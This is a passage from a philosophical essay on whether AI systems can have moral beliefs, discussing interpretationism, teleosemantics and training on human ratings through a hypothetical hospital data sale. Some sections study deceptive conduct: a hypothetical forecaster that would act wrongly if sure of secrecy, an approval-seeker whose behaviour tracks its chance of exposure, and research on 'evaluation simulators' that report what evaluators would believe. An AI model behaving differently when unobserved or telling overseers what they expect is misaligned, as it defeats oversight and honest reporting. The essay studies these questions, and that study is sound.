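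How the communal version applies to an AI system depends on whether the system can belong to the community it learned from. The forecaster learned the word "wrong" from people whose moral judgments generally motivate them, and it uses the word to talk to them. A human amoralist raised among those people would count as a member, and it isn't obvious why the forecaster wouldn't. But if its community consists of systems like itself, it resembles a member of the imagined community in which nobody has ever cared about right and wrong.

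Internalists who deny that the unmoved state is a moral belief still have to say what it is. Hare's answer is that it is a belief about what people call wrong, but this doesn't fit, because the state changes when the patients consent and not when public opinion changes. A better answer is that the forecaster has accurate beliefs about the facts that make the sale wrong, such as the missing consent, and about what usually follows from such facts, but doesn't judge the sale wrong. It would then neither believe that the sale is wrong nor merely predict that people will say so.

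## Is being best interpreted as believing an act wrong enough?

Interpretationism attributes beliefs to a system based on its behaviour, whereas the functionalist test looks at what one of its internal states does. On the interpretationist view, a system believes that the hospital's sale was wrong if the best overall interpretation of what it does, and of what it would do in other situations, includes that belief. On the version stated in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024), a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. The system needn't be conscious, and no particular part of it has to correspond to the belief.

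### Belief and desire come as a pair

Daniel Dennett presented an early version of the idea in *Intentional Systems* (1971), which is about systems whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. He later held that any system whose behaviour we can predict well in this way is a believer in the fullest sense.

Donald Davidson came to a similar view through language. He imagined an interpreter who knows none of a speaker's words and has to work out what she means and what she believes at the same time. If the speaker applies an unknown word to the hospital's sale, she might mean "wrong" and believe the sale was wrong, or mean "generous" and believe it was generous. Under Davidson's principle of charity, the interpreter should prefer a reading on which the speaker is mostly right and mostly consistent. David Lewis extended charity to desires. He thought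 an interpreter should ascribe beliefs and desires that give the subject good reasons for her actions and are roughly the ones we would have had in her place and with her history.

On Robert Stalnaker's definitions, an interpreter has to work out beliefs and desires together, because each is defined in terms of the other. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that belief, along with one's others, were true. So no single act reveals a belief. Suppose a hospital clerk deletes an email from the company that buys the hospital's records. She may believe the sales are wrong and want to prevent the next one, or believe they are fine and want to hide them from the auditors. To tell which, we have to look at what else she does, such as whether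 she sends a copy to the regulator.

### Pure and supplemented versions

*AI Wellbeing* uses the philosopher William Child's distinction between pure and supplemented interpretationism. On the pure version, being interpretable as having a belief is enough to have it. The philosopher Curry holds that to believe is to be aptly interpretable as believing. The supplemented version requires something more.

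We could interpret a thermometer as believing that the room is cold and wanting to tell us so, which is why someone might want a further requirement for belief. Dennett answers that such an interpretation counts only if it explains the system better than treating the system as a physical object or an artifact would. For a thermometer it doesn't, because anyone who knows what the device is for can already predict what it will show.

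That condition is still about explanation, and some philosophers also want conditions on a system's internal workings. Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length and looks up its next line. We could interpret its conversation as easily as a person's, but few people would say that the machine believes anything. Interpretationists who add internal conditions can exclude it by requiring the system to work out its answers, or by requiring that a single internal state affect many of them. Such requirements bring back the tests of internal states that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed. The pure version of interpretationism, which has no internal conditions, is more distinctive, and it faces a difficulty that doesn't depend on unusual machines like Block's.

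### Two interpretations of one refusal

Suppose the hospital asks the assistant to draft a contract for another secret sale, and the assistant refuses. On the moral interpretation, it believes the sale would be wrong and wants to avoid wrongdoing. On the approval interpretation, it believes people would condemn the sale and wants their approval. Either combination of belief and desire gives it a good reason to refuse.

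The refusal does count against the version of the approval interpretation in which the assistant cares only about pleasing its user. The hospital was the user and wanted help, so such an assistant would have drafted the contract. If the assistant was seeking approval, it must have been somebody else's. If it was the public's, the two interpretations make different predictions in several situations.

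| Situation | Moral interpretation | Approval interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| The public would condemn the sale | Refuses | Refuses |
| The public knows all the facts and would applaud | Refuses | Helps |
| Nobody will ever find out | Refuses | Helps, if the sale serves its task |
| The patients did not consent, but the public thinks they did and approves | Refuses | Helps |
| The patients consented, but the public thinks they did not and is angry | Helps | Refuses |

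The cases in which the assistant knows that the public is mistaken about consent are especially useful. An assistant trained to turn down anything involving patient records would refuse in every row, so it would look principled only where the patients had not consented. It would be easier to explain as an artifact with a crude filter than as an agent with either set of beliefs and desires.

A situation with no audience is hard to create because the assistant may suspect a test. Suppose an approval-seeker values the sale at 10 units and would lose 100 if the public found out. It will sell only if it thinks the chance of exposure is below 10%. If it always thinks the chance is 10% or more, it will never sell, and it will look just like an assistant that thinks the sale is wrong. The researcher can address this by increasing the value of the sale. If the sale is worth 50 units, the approval-seeker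 will sell whenever it thinks the chance of exposure is below 50%. An assistant that believes the sale is wrong might also sell for a large enough reward, but the size of that reward shouldn't depend on the chance of exposure.

Bito and colleagues found that most models conformed more when votes were public, which fits the approval interpretation. But those votes were about fruit, and people with sincere moral beliefs also conform more in public.

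### Can charity or simplicity break a tie?

As with the functionalist's opinion test, the researcher has to guess whose opinion matters to the system. A defender of the approval interpretation can therefore explain almost any result by choosing a different audience. If the assistant refuses to do something the public approves of, perhaps it wants the approval of its developers, or of imaginary people who know all the facts and think carefully. With a suitable audience, the two interpretations predict the same behaviour in every row of the table.

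Simplicity seems to favor the moral interpretation here. To know whether well-informed, careful people would approve, the assistant has to consider the missing consent, the secrecy and the good that the clinic does, as it would if it were judging the sale itself. Adding the audience to our interpretation therefore doesn't help us predict what the assistant will do. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) make a similar argument about a game of Dungeons & Dragons in which Roberta plays a queen and Callum plays a bard. We can predict the game from the two players' minds as well as we could if we also gave the queen and the bard minds of their own, so we shouldn't add those extra minds.

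However, the argument from simplicity is weaker for language models than for people. A model can answer questions about what people think, so an interpreter already has to credit it with many beliefs about public opinion. When the audience is real, the approval interpretation is simpler because it reuses these beliefs, while the moral interpretation adds a separate set about right and wrong. This advantage shrinks as the audience becomes more idealized, because beliefs about what actual people say help less in predicting what ideal people would say. If the defender has to invent an audience, simplicity counts against the approval interpretation.

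Charity about beliefs doesn't help much in deciding which belief the assistant has, because if we assume the sale is wrong, both candidates are true: the sale is wrong, and people do condemn it. Charity helps more in deciding what the assistant means by "wrong". If it says that people are mistaken to call a sale wrong, a charitable interpreter can't take "wrong" to mean "condemned by people", just as Hare's reading didn't fit the data broker who contradicted everyone around her. But this only settles what the word means, and an assistant that seeks approval can use "wrong" in its ordinary sense to say things it doesn't believe.

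Lewis's version of charity about desires gives some support to each interpretation. It favors the moral interpretation because wanting to avoid wrongdoing is better than wanting applause. But Lewis also asks what we would want if we had the subject's history. If the assistant's history consists largely of rewards for answers that somebody liked, we might expect it to want approval.

If the two interpretations are still tied after all this, a pure interpretationist has to say there is no fact about which belief the assistant has. That isn't absurd, since some questions about people's motives may have no answer either. But it is odd if the two interpretations correspond to different processes inside the assistant, which researchers could in principle tell apart. This seems a good reason to prefer a supplemented version of interpretationism for AI systems, at least for breaking ties.

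### Do language models do enough to have beliefs?

The choice between interpretations matters only if the assistant's behaviour supports some interpretation in terms of beliefs and desires. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) think it is still an open question whether language models have stable enough dispositions to act. They don't see it as a problem that most models only produce text, because a person who could act only by writing could still have beliefs and desires, and models behave strategically in games. In the Ultimatum Game, for instance, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. An early version of ChatGPT tended to make higher offers if it had previously played as the receiver.

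Goldstein and Levinstein find coding agents even more impressive. An agent that breaks a large task into parts, writes the code, tests it and changes its plan when a test fails is naturally described as having beliefs about the code and wanting it to work. But they also see complications, because the user sets the agent's goal, each session starts without memories of the last, and the agent's tendencies come from several kinds of training and instruction that may not add up to a single set of goals.

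These complications don't all apply to the refusal. The assistant refused what its user asked it to do, so its goal can't have come from that request. Some agents also don't start afresh each time. *AI Wellbeing* describes agents in a simulated town that keep a written record of what they observe and plan. One of them, whose description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident and asked what activities they would like. All those conversations would be hard to explain without mentioning the party. The third complication is more serious for moral belief, because a refusal from one narrow part of the training might have little to do with how the assistant acts elsewhere.

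Lederman and Mahowald offer a different kind of evidence. They consider the view that language models, like libraries or photocopiers, pass on what people have written and have no beliefs of their own. This view can explain how a model's new sentences have meaning, because they inherit it from the words and structures in the training text. It has more trouble explaining how a name the model invents can refer to something new. Suppose the assistant called its first draft of a privacy policy "Larkspur" and later used the name correctly. The name couldn't have inherited its reference from the training text, since nobody had used it for that draft. The reference would be easy to explain if the assistant intended to refer to the draft.

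Given interpretationism, this is a reasonable argument for crediting models with some attitudes, but it does little to show that any of those attitudes are moral beliefs. A model can intend to refer to a draft while holding any view, or none, about whether selling patients' data is wrong.

### Quasi-belief

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers describes models as having quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which lets us discuss what a model believes without first settling whether it has real beliefs. A system quasi-believes something if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a system that believes it. Congdon (2025) points out in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that this is the interpretationist's definition of belief, except that Chalmers uses it to define a new term instead of offering it as a theory of belief. Congdon thinks, for example, that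 Claude seems to quasi-believe that animal welfare is important.

The term helps because people who disagree about whether machines can believe anything can still agree on what an assistant quasi-believes. But it doesn't help us choose between the two interpretations of the refusal. The assistant might quasi-believe that the sale is wrong and quasi-desire to avoid wrongdoing, or quasi-believe that people condemn the sale and quasi-desire their approval. Chalmers's proposal lets us set aside whether these attitudes are really beliefs and desires, but the two interpretations differ over what the assistant quasi-believes and quasi-desires.

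### How stable does the behaviour have to be?

Goldstein and Levinstein call instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. If a small change to the prompt reverses what a model does, it is hard to see the model as pursuing any goal. Two experiments from 2026 measured this instability in moral judgments, and both reported large effects, mainly in small models.

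Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, put short passages about mild experiences, such as a pleasant picnic or a foul smell, before moral questions that had nothing to do with them. In one part of the experiment, four models chose between an action that follows a moral rule and one that breaks it. The researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two actions:

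moral share = *P*(follows the rule) / (*P*(follows the rule) + *P*(breaks the rule)).

In clear-cut cases, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant passages reduced this share by more than 30 percentage points on average for Llama-3.2-3B. But pleasant and neutral passages reduced it too. Compared with neutral passages, the largest effect of unpleasant ones was a little over 10 points, so most of Llama's drop probably came from adding any irrelevant passage to the prompt. GPT-4.1, the only large model in the experiment, showed no significant change when it judged other people's conduct, although unpleasant passages did affect its own choices in the clear-cut cases. Letting a model reason before it answered reduced the effect but did not remove it.

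Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, added an emotion to first-person descriptions of an act and had seven models rate how acceptable the act was. One test used groups of four similar claims, two reasonable and two unreasonable. For example, it is reasonable to expect a boyfriend to buy dinner because it is an anniversary or a birthday, but not because his brother has died or because one has cheated on him. Adding the same negative emotion to all four claims led Llama-3.1-8B to rate the unreasonable pair above the reasonable pair in 20% of groups. GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash did so in 3% or 4% of groups, whether the emotion was positive or negative.

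The emotions were also sometimes relevant. Some of the researchers' templates began "Out of anger" or "Out of compassion", which gives a motive for the act, and a thoughtful judge might well consider the motive. That could explain some of the changes in the ratings of single acts. It doesn't explain the reversals well, because anger doesn't make cheating a better reason than an anniversary to expect dinner.

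We can estimate how much instability an interpretation can survive. Keeling and Street take from Dennett the idea that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list of the data. Suppose a researcher records 1,000 decisions to help or refuse, with each answer about equally common. Listing them takes 1,000 bits. Stating the moral interpretation takes, say, 100 bits, and the researcher then has to list the exceptions to it. If a share *e* of the decisions are exceptions, the total length is about

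100 + 1,000 × *H*(*e*), where *H*(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*).

If 4% of the decisions are exceptions, the total is about 342 bits. At 20% it is about 822, which is still shorter than the list, and the interpretation stops saving bits at just under 32%. So even quite erratic behaviour can contain a real pattern, which fits Chalmers's view that a core of consistency is enough for ascribing many quasi-beliefs. Rival interpretations can be measured the same way, and the approval interpretation might describe the same decisions in fewer bits.

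Some apparent instability may even be evidence for a rival interpretation. When Shaw and colleagues let Qwen3-4B reason, it considered what someone would be *likely* to do after the experience in the passage, and suggested that the person might be in a bad mood. The mood was a distraction if the model was judging which action is right, but relevant if it was predicting what a person in that mood would do. Charity therefore favors interpreting the model's answer as a prediction of what the person would do, rather than as a moral judgment or a prediction of other people's moral judgments.

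People's moral behaviour is unstable too. Psychologists have reported that shoppers are more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls and that people are less helpful near a noisy lawnmower, although critics dispute some experiments of this kind. Nobody concludes that these people have no moral beliefs. In Saim and Jiang's comparison, four people rated 100 of the situations and showed no consistent response to emotion as a group. But adding a negative emotion changed one person's average rating by −0.26 points on a seven-point scale and another's by +0.85. GPT-5.1's average changed by −0.24 on the full set. Four people are too few to say much about humans, but their ratings give no reason to think that GPT-5.1 is too unstable to have moral beliefs while people are not.

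Less stable models can be interpreted as falling between belief and no belief. Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, describes "in-between" cases, in which it is not quite right to say either that a person has a belief or that they lack it. A nurse who condemns the sale in meetings but shrugs it off after a long shift may be such a case. Llama-3.1-8B may be another, if it has moral beliefs at all.

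### Whose belief would it be?

A model can condemn the sale in one conversation and defend it in another, where the user has asked it to play the hospital's finance director. This looks like a contradiction if the belief has to belong to the model as a whole. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each session might instead produce a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Chalmers also holds that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, not to the abstract model or the hardware.

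This removes the contradiction, but perhaps too easily. Shaw and colleagues gave the model each passage in a separate prompt. If every prompt creates a new agent, Llama with the passage about a foul smell and Llama with the passage about a picnic were two agents that disagreed, and neither was unstable. No experiment with separate prompts could then show that a model's moral views are unstable. A fairer test would introduce the distraction after the assistant had given its verdict, in the same conversation, which neither experiment did.

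The belief could instead belong to a character that the system plays. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) holds that we shouldn't ascribe beliefs to the dialogue system itself, although a character it plays can appear to have them. Keeling and Street argue that such characters can really have beliefs. When Roberta plays a queen, the queen has no mind of her own because Roberta's mind explains everything the queen does. A language model, they argue, has no coherent psychology behind the character, so the character is the best candidate for a mind. The character also differs from Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*. Two people who predict whether an assistant will refuse a request can find out which of them is right, but they would have nothing to check their guesses against if they tried to predict what Wilson "thinks".

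The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks these lasting characters are an illusion, because successive replies in one conversation may come from computers in different cities. This doesn't seem decisive. *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?* borrows Chalmers's comparison to an online shopping cart, which also runs on many machines around the world. If each machine has the same record of the conversation and the same dispositions, it shouldn't matter to an interpretationist which machine writes the next reply.

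But the same reply weakens part of Keeling and Street's own argument. They deny that the underlying model has a mind partly because many copies and versions of it may contribute to a conversation. If identical copies can sustain one character, they could presumably also sustain one mind behind it. Their better reason is that, outside a dialogue, models trained as assistants behave much like plain text predictors, which suggests that no persistent agent is playing the character. They acknowledge that this evidence is early.

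If there is nothing behind the assistant character, its consistent refusals are evidence of what the character believes. If a single agent with its own goals lies behind every character, the assistant's condemnation of the sale is like a line spoken by Roberta's queen, and we need to know that agent's goals. Goldstein and Levinstein consider a similar idea as another reply to the problem of instability. The model may have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and its statements may vary between sessions because they don't express its beliefs. This would make the model more coherent and its moral statements less trustworthy.

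For ordinary assistants, the character within a conversation seems the best candidate for the believer for now. Post-training gives the default character much the same dispositions each time, so "the assistant believes the sale is wrong" can be shorthand for what that character believes in nearly every conversation where the subject comes up. Keeling and Street would call a character only a potential mind until someone brings it out in conversation. They allow a character to change gradually and remain the same one, as a person does, but a prompt that suddenly overrides its usual behaviour may replace it with another. If an assistant is argued into approving the sale, it has perhaps changed its mind, but if it approves immediately after such a prompt, the believer may be a different character.

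### How the four sample systems do

The **verdict classifier** has no moral beliefs by this test. We can predict its labels from what it was built to do and the ratings it learned from, and attributing to it a desire to avoid wrongdoing would explain nothing more.

The **text predictor** condemns the sale in an editorial and justifies it in the finance director's speech. Its behaviour as a whole is easiest to explain as predicting the next word. If it played the finance director in a long conversation, a character with beliefs of its own might emerge. That character would believe the sale was justified, but its beliefs would no more belong to the predictor than the editorial writer's would.

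The assistant is a serious candidate for moral belief because recent models behave consistently enough to interpret, and a moral belief could explain why the assistant refuses a user's request. Whether the moral interpretation fits better than the approval interpretation depends on what the assistant does when the public approves of the sale, when nobody is watching and when it knows that people are mistaken about consent. If it refuses only when the patients have not consented, and its refusals don't vary with the chance of exposure, a pure interpretationist should say that it believes the sale is wrong.

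The **strategic forecaster** believes that people would condemn the sale and wants to avoid their opposition. It may never reveal this in public, but interpretationists count what a system would do as well as what it has done, and the forecaster would sell the records if it were confident of secrecy. Its additional state, which tracks consent and compensation without affecting its choices, gives an interpreter little evidence of a moral belief. If the forecaster would use that state to answer questions honestly when it had nothing to gain or lose, an interpreter has some reason to say that it has a moral belief but is indifferent to it. If the state would never affect anything the forecaster said or did, a pure interpretationist has no reason to call it a belief.

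## Did training give the system's states the function of tracking wrongness?

When a system's behaviour fits two interpretations equally well, its history may still favour one of them. Defenders of teleosemantics think that a state's function fixes what it represents, so they look to how the system was trained. On this view, an internal state that training shaped to pick out wrongful acts represents wrongness, while one shaped to pick out acts that people condemn represents their verdicts, even if every act the system has encountered was both wrong and condemned.

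The relevant notion of function comes from biology. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals with hearts survived, so only the pumping is its function. A function also sets a standard for working properly, so a heart is defective if it stops pumping but not if it beats silently.

### How a function gives a state its content

Philosophers usually explain the theory with a frog. When a fly passes, a state occurs in the frog's visual system that makes its tongue shoot out. Frogs with this link caught more food and left more offspring. That past success explains why frogs still have the state, so its function is to occur when there is a fly to catch, and it represents a fly. If the frog snaps at a speck of dirt, it has misrepresented the dirt as a fly (Grindrod 2024, *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*).

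Much of the theory's appeal is that it allows for error. If a state represented whatever caused it, the frog's state would represent flies and dirt alike and could never be mistaken. The theory also doesn't require a state to be accurate very often. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm does them much less harm than a missed predator. So a state could have the function of tracking wrongness and still be inaccurate on many moral questions.

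In Ruth Millikan's version of the theory, a state's content derives from the function of the system that produces it, as Goldstein and Levinstein explain. This allows for new contents. A person can have a belief about the sale of patients' data, even though condemning it never helped her ancestors survive, if the system that produces her beliefs has a suitable function. Fred Dretske held that a state represents what it carried information about at the end of the period in which the subject learned to use it. Nicholas Shea also thinks that learning can establish the right kind of history without natural selection, which makes the theory easier to apply to machines.

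The frog is also the standard example of the theory's main difficulty. Karen Neander, writing about toads, held that their visual states represent small, dark, moving things, since those are what reliably produce the states. On that view, an animal that snaps at drifting dirt has represented it correctly but been unlucky. Neander's view fits what the animal's eyes can detect, but someone who asks what fed it will say that the state represents flies. The animal's history doesn't obviously settle the matter, because most small, dark, moving things where its ancestors hunted were food.

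### Training as a kind of selection

Training has an effect on language models similar to that of natural selection on animals, although models aren't bred from competing ancestors. The training loss measures how badly a model did on its training examples. The training procedure repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it processes its input, to lower the loss. Arrangements of weights that help tend to stay, and others tend to disappear. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore think that an arrangement's function depends on how it helped to lower the loss, much as a biological trait's function depends on how it helped an animal's ancestors.

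Natural selection works on random mutations, whereas training changes the weights in a direction calculated to reduce the loss. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss this difference but don't think it matters, because both processes establish a goal and a difference between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. That seems right. A darts player who corrects her aim after every throw isn't making random changes either, but the habits she ends up with are plainly for hitting the target.

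*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (Wu 2026) raises a more basic objection: a system can acquire the function of responding to a sign only if it is already organised to use signs, so teleosemantics can't explain how anything first came to represent. This may be a fair criticism of teleosemantics as a theory of where representation comes from. But even if we grant that the system represents something, we still need to know whether it represents wrongness or people's verdicts.

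### A thousand labelled acts

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on descriptions of 1,000 acts, each with the label that most raters gave it. Suppose also that we know which acts were really wrong, and that the majority was right about 980 of them. It misjudged the other 20 because raters excused acts like the hospital's sale whenever the money paid for something popular. A state that tracks wrongness will match 980 labels, and one that tracks the majority verdict will match all 1,000.

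A gap of 20 acts makes a large difference to the loss. A common loss function adds up −ln *p* over the examples, where *p* is the probability the system gave to the label in the data. If the system gives 99% probability to the label its state indicates, each match with the data adds about 0.01 and each mismatch about 4.6. The total is about 10 for the state that tracks verdicts and 102 for the one that tracks wrongness, so training will favour the state that tracks verdicts. If the classifier ends up with that state, it does so partly because the state matched the raters' mistaken verdicts in those 20 cases. According to teleosemantics, the state then has the function of tracking verdicts, and it is working properly when the classifier labels the hospital's sale acceptable.

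If the raters made no mistakes, each state matches all 1,000 labels and has a loss of about 10, so we can't tell them apart by their record of success. The developer might hope to do better by having ethicists correct the 20 mistaken labels in the original data.

| What the state tracks | Raters' labels, 20 mistakes | Raters' labels, no mistakes | Labels corrected by ethicists |
|---|---|---|---|
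| Wrongness | 980 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The majority's verdicts | 1,000 | 1,000 | 980 |
| The ethicists' verdicts | 980 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The corrected labels count against a state that tracks majority opinion, but a state that tracks the ethicists' verdicts now does as well as one that tracks wrongness. A state that tracks the verdicts of whoever supplies the labels will match every label.

When the scores are tied, we could look at why the state succeeded, as we did with the frog. Training reinforced the state because it helped the classifier agree with the labels, which suggests that the state is about verdicts. But the classifier could detect features in the descriptions, such as missing consent or secrecy, which suggests that the state is about those features. Neither fact directly favours wrongness. However, the raters may have condemned the acts because the acts were wrong. In that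 case wrongness also helps to explain the state's success, because it explains the verdicts that the state was trained to match.

Training on verdicts doesn't rule out a state that tracks wrongness, even when the raters are sometimes mistaken. The classifier could have one state for wrongness and another that detects when popular benefits will lead people to excuse a wrong. Together they would match all 1,000 labels, and training would have kept the first state because it tracked wrongness. A state for wrongness would be useful if wrongness summarized what most verdicts have in common, but less so if the classifier could predict verdicts just as easily from harm, consent and secrecy.

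Finding a state that lines up with wrongness wouldn't be enough to show that training gave it the function of tracking wrongness. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, discusses cases in which relations among a model's internal states mirror relations among things in the world. In some models, for example, words for similar colours produce similar patterns of activity. Williams warns that a match with one structure may be a by-product of a match with another, and that the second match may be the one that better explains what the system does. If a model's states ranked acts from trivial to monstrous, the ranking would match both how wrong the acts are and how strongly people condemn them.

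### What pre-training rewards

In pre-training, the "label" is the next word of a text. Grindrod doubts that this task can give a model's states any function that involves the world. He imagines a sophisticated artificial language in which no word refers to anything. A model could learn to predict texts in this language very well, even though there would be nothing for its states to be about.

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next word, from ultimate functions it may acquire by doing so. Their best example is a model trained only on records of moves in the board game Othello. The most efficient way to predict the next move is to learn which moves the rules allow, so the model plausibly acquires the function of tracking legal moves. They present this as a speculative extension of their view, and it works best in narrow domains like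 games.

Morality doesn't constrain what people write as strictly as the rules of Othello constrain players' moves. Suppose the training data contains 100 articles about the hospital, of which 70 condemn the sale and 30 defend it. A state that tracked each writer's opinion could help the model predict which verdict comes next, but a state that tracked only whether the sale was wrong couldn't, because it would be the same for every article. Pre-training therefore puts strong pressure on a model to represent opinions and much weaker pressure on it to represent wrongness.

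*Are language models rational?* concludes more generally that the states of pre-trained models aren't beliefs, even if they represent the world. A belief is defective if it is false, but the standard for a pre-trained model's states is how well they help to predict the data. A false but simpler picture of the world would meet that standard if it predicted the text better.

This argument seems too strict. Natural selection kept accurate vision because it helped animals survive, but a hallucination is still a defect in vision, even when it is harmless. So a state can have the function of being accurate even if accuracy was useful only as a means to something else. If pre-training had kept a state because it accurately tracked wrongness, the state could be defective when it failed to do so. But it is unclear whether such a state would have been useful in pre-training.

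### Training on ratings and training for truthfulness

The philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2021) had already raised the problem of human ratings in *Making AI Intelligible*, using a case outside ethics. They imagine a bank that refuses Lucie a mortgage because an AI system called SmartCredit has given her a score of 550. Its developers trained it on millions of old cases until its scores matched those of human credit assessors. Lucie asks what makes "550" a measure of her creditworthiness. Given how SmartCredit was trained, the score might instead be a prediction of what an assessor would have said.

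The bank can correct for its assessors' prejudices because it can find out which borrowers repaid their loans. If it retrained SmartCredit on repayments, a state that copied those prejudices would lead to worse predictions than one that tracked the risk of default. A developer who wants to train a system to track wrongness has no such record to check the raters' judgments against.

Developers of assistants often try to reward truth itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank a model's answers by standards such as honesty and harmlessness, and the developer uses the rankings to reward the model. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that when the standards include truthfulness, the model acquires the function of producing statements that fit the facts. *Are language models rational?* also allows that such training can turn a model's states into beliefs by making truth part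 of their function. Training on text can do the same if developers chose the text for its truth, but not if the text just happens to be true.

Grindrod objects that it would be odd if a procedure as marginal as post-training made the difference between states that are about the world and states that are about nothing, because most of what impresses us about these models comes from pre-training. The objection isn't very strong against teleosemantics, because on that theory a state's function depends on what the training selected for, and a short period can select for something new. Post-training is also a much larger part of building a model now than it was for the models he discusses.

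*Are language models rational?* briefly mentions a more serious worry, that human feedback may connect a model only to what the raters *believe* is true. This is manageable for many factual questions, because a rater can look up the answer and mark the model down for repeating a popular mistake, but she can't look up whether the hospital acted wrongly.

More hopefully, training on questions with checkable answers might give a model a general state whose function is to mark claims as true, whatever they are about. That state could then apply to "the sale was wrong" even if no rater had ever been able to check a moral claim. Cognitivists should find this possibility attractive. But the developer would need some assurance that the model had learned to mark what is true rather than what its raters would accept.

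Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a prompt can give a model a temporary function. If a user shows a model a few color words with their correct numerical codes, the examples set a standard for its next answers, and the model learns from them for the rest of the conversation. A user could try this with morality by showing the model a few acts and saying which were wrong. But the examples would be the user's own verdicts, so they would leave the same ambiguity as the raters' labels.

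### Eliciting latent knowledge

AI safety researchers face the same ambiguity when they try to train a system to report honestly on things its developers can't observe. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge in 2021. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that says whether computer code is correct. A human engineer labels the training examples, all correctly. The system might learn to report whether the code is correct or what the engineer would conclude. The two policies do equally well until the code has a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice.

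Friedl and colleagues define an answer as honest if the system considers no other answer more probable. So if a system is 95% sure that the sale was wrong, it answers honestly by saying "wrong". They call a system an evaluation simulator if it gives the answer that its evaluator would consider most probable.

One of their theorems applies when evaluators make mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict. Every robustly capable system, meaning one that would earn the most reward possible under any change to its environment, is then an evaluation simulator. The example of 1,000 acts with 20 mistakes fits this case because the mistakes had a pattern. If they had been random, no state could have predicted them on new acts, and honesty might still have been the best policy.

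The impossibility theorem, from June 2026, covers evaluators who make no mistakes in training but would make some in other circumstances. If the training procedure doesn't favour any one of the systems that perform optimally in training, it may produce the simulator. So no training based only on feedback about a system's behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct.

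The theorem shows that training may produce a simulator, but not how likely this is. A real training procedure might favor honest systems over simulators, for instance if it tends to find simpler solutions and honesty is simpler. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that look inside the system, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, to provide feedback. They also assume that the developers and the system divide the world into the same variables, and that every question clearly refers to one of those variables.

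That last assumption is a strong one for moral questions. It requires wrongness to be a variable in the world whose value the system and its developers could both be trying to find out, and expressivists would reject that. Even if we accept it, the moral case is harder than the one about code, because an engineer can run a program to see whether it fails, while any evaluator has to infer whether an act was wrong.

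The theorems are about what a system reports, and a simulator could represent more than it reports. Friedl and colleagues rely on an earlier result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt. It shows that, under certain conditions, a system that performs well however its environment changes must have learned roughly what causes what in that environment. If the wrongness of acts is among the causes of people's verdicts, a good enough simulator would have to represent wrongness to predict the verdicts. So training on verdicts might produce a state about wrongness after all, provided that wrongness can cause anything.

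### What could connect a state to wrongness?

Richard Boyd and other naturalists, who hold that moral properties are natural ones, have an account of how training could do this. Sayre-McCord (1997), in *'Good' On Twin Earth*, explains it by comparison with water. The word "water" referred to H₂O long before anyone knew chemistry, because H₂O was what people were responding to when they used it. On the naturalist account, "good" likewise refers to whatever natural property regulates our use of the word in the right way, even if nobody can yet say what that property is, and the same would go for "wrong".

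If this is correct, a language model could inherit the connection, because some property of acts influences what people call wrong, and what people write influences how the model uses the word. Dogkas denies that this is possible in *Trustworthy AI and Mechanical Expressivism*, a 2026 workshop paper, arguing that a language model has no causal connection to moral facts and only expresses a statistical average of human attitudes. But an indirect connection is often enough. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that most people have never been near enriched uranium and can still think about it, because they learned the word from others who learned it from others. Dogkas would need to explain why such a chain works for uranium but not for wrongness.

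Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised a well-known objection to the naturalist account itself. They imagine a Moral Twin Earth, where people use "right" and "good" much as we do, to recommend, praise and blame. They suppose that our use of "right" responds to what produces the most pleasure overall, while the Twin Earthers' use responds to conformity with certain socially accepted rules. It seems obvious that we disagree with the Twin Earthers when they call an act right and we call it wrong. But if each word refers to the property that regulates its use, then "right" means different things on the two planets, and we aren't disagreeing, just as we wouldn't be disagreeing about water if their "water" named another liquid.

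The objection also applies to models. Suppose a developer trains one assistant on each planet, and the two give opposite answers about whether selling the hospital is wrong. On the naturalist account, both could be correct because each is talking about a different property. Both could also be correct if they were only predicting what people will say, since each would be predicting the opinion of its own public. So although the account was supposed to separate wrongness from local opinion, it implies that the assistants disagree no more than two pollsters reporting on different publics do.

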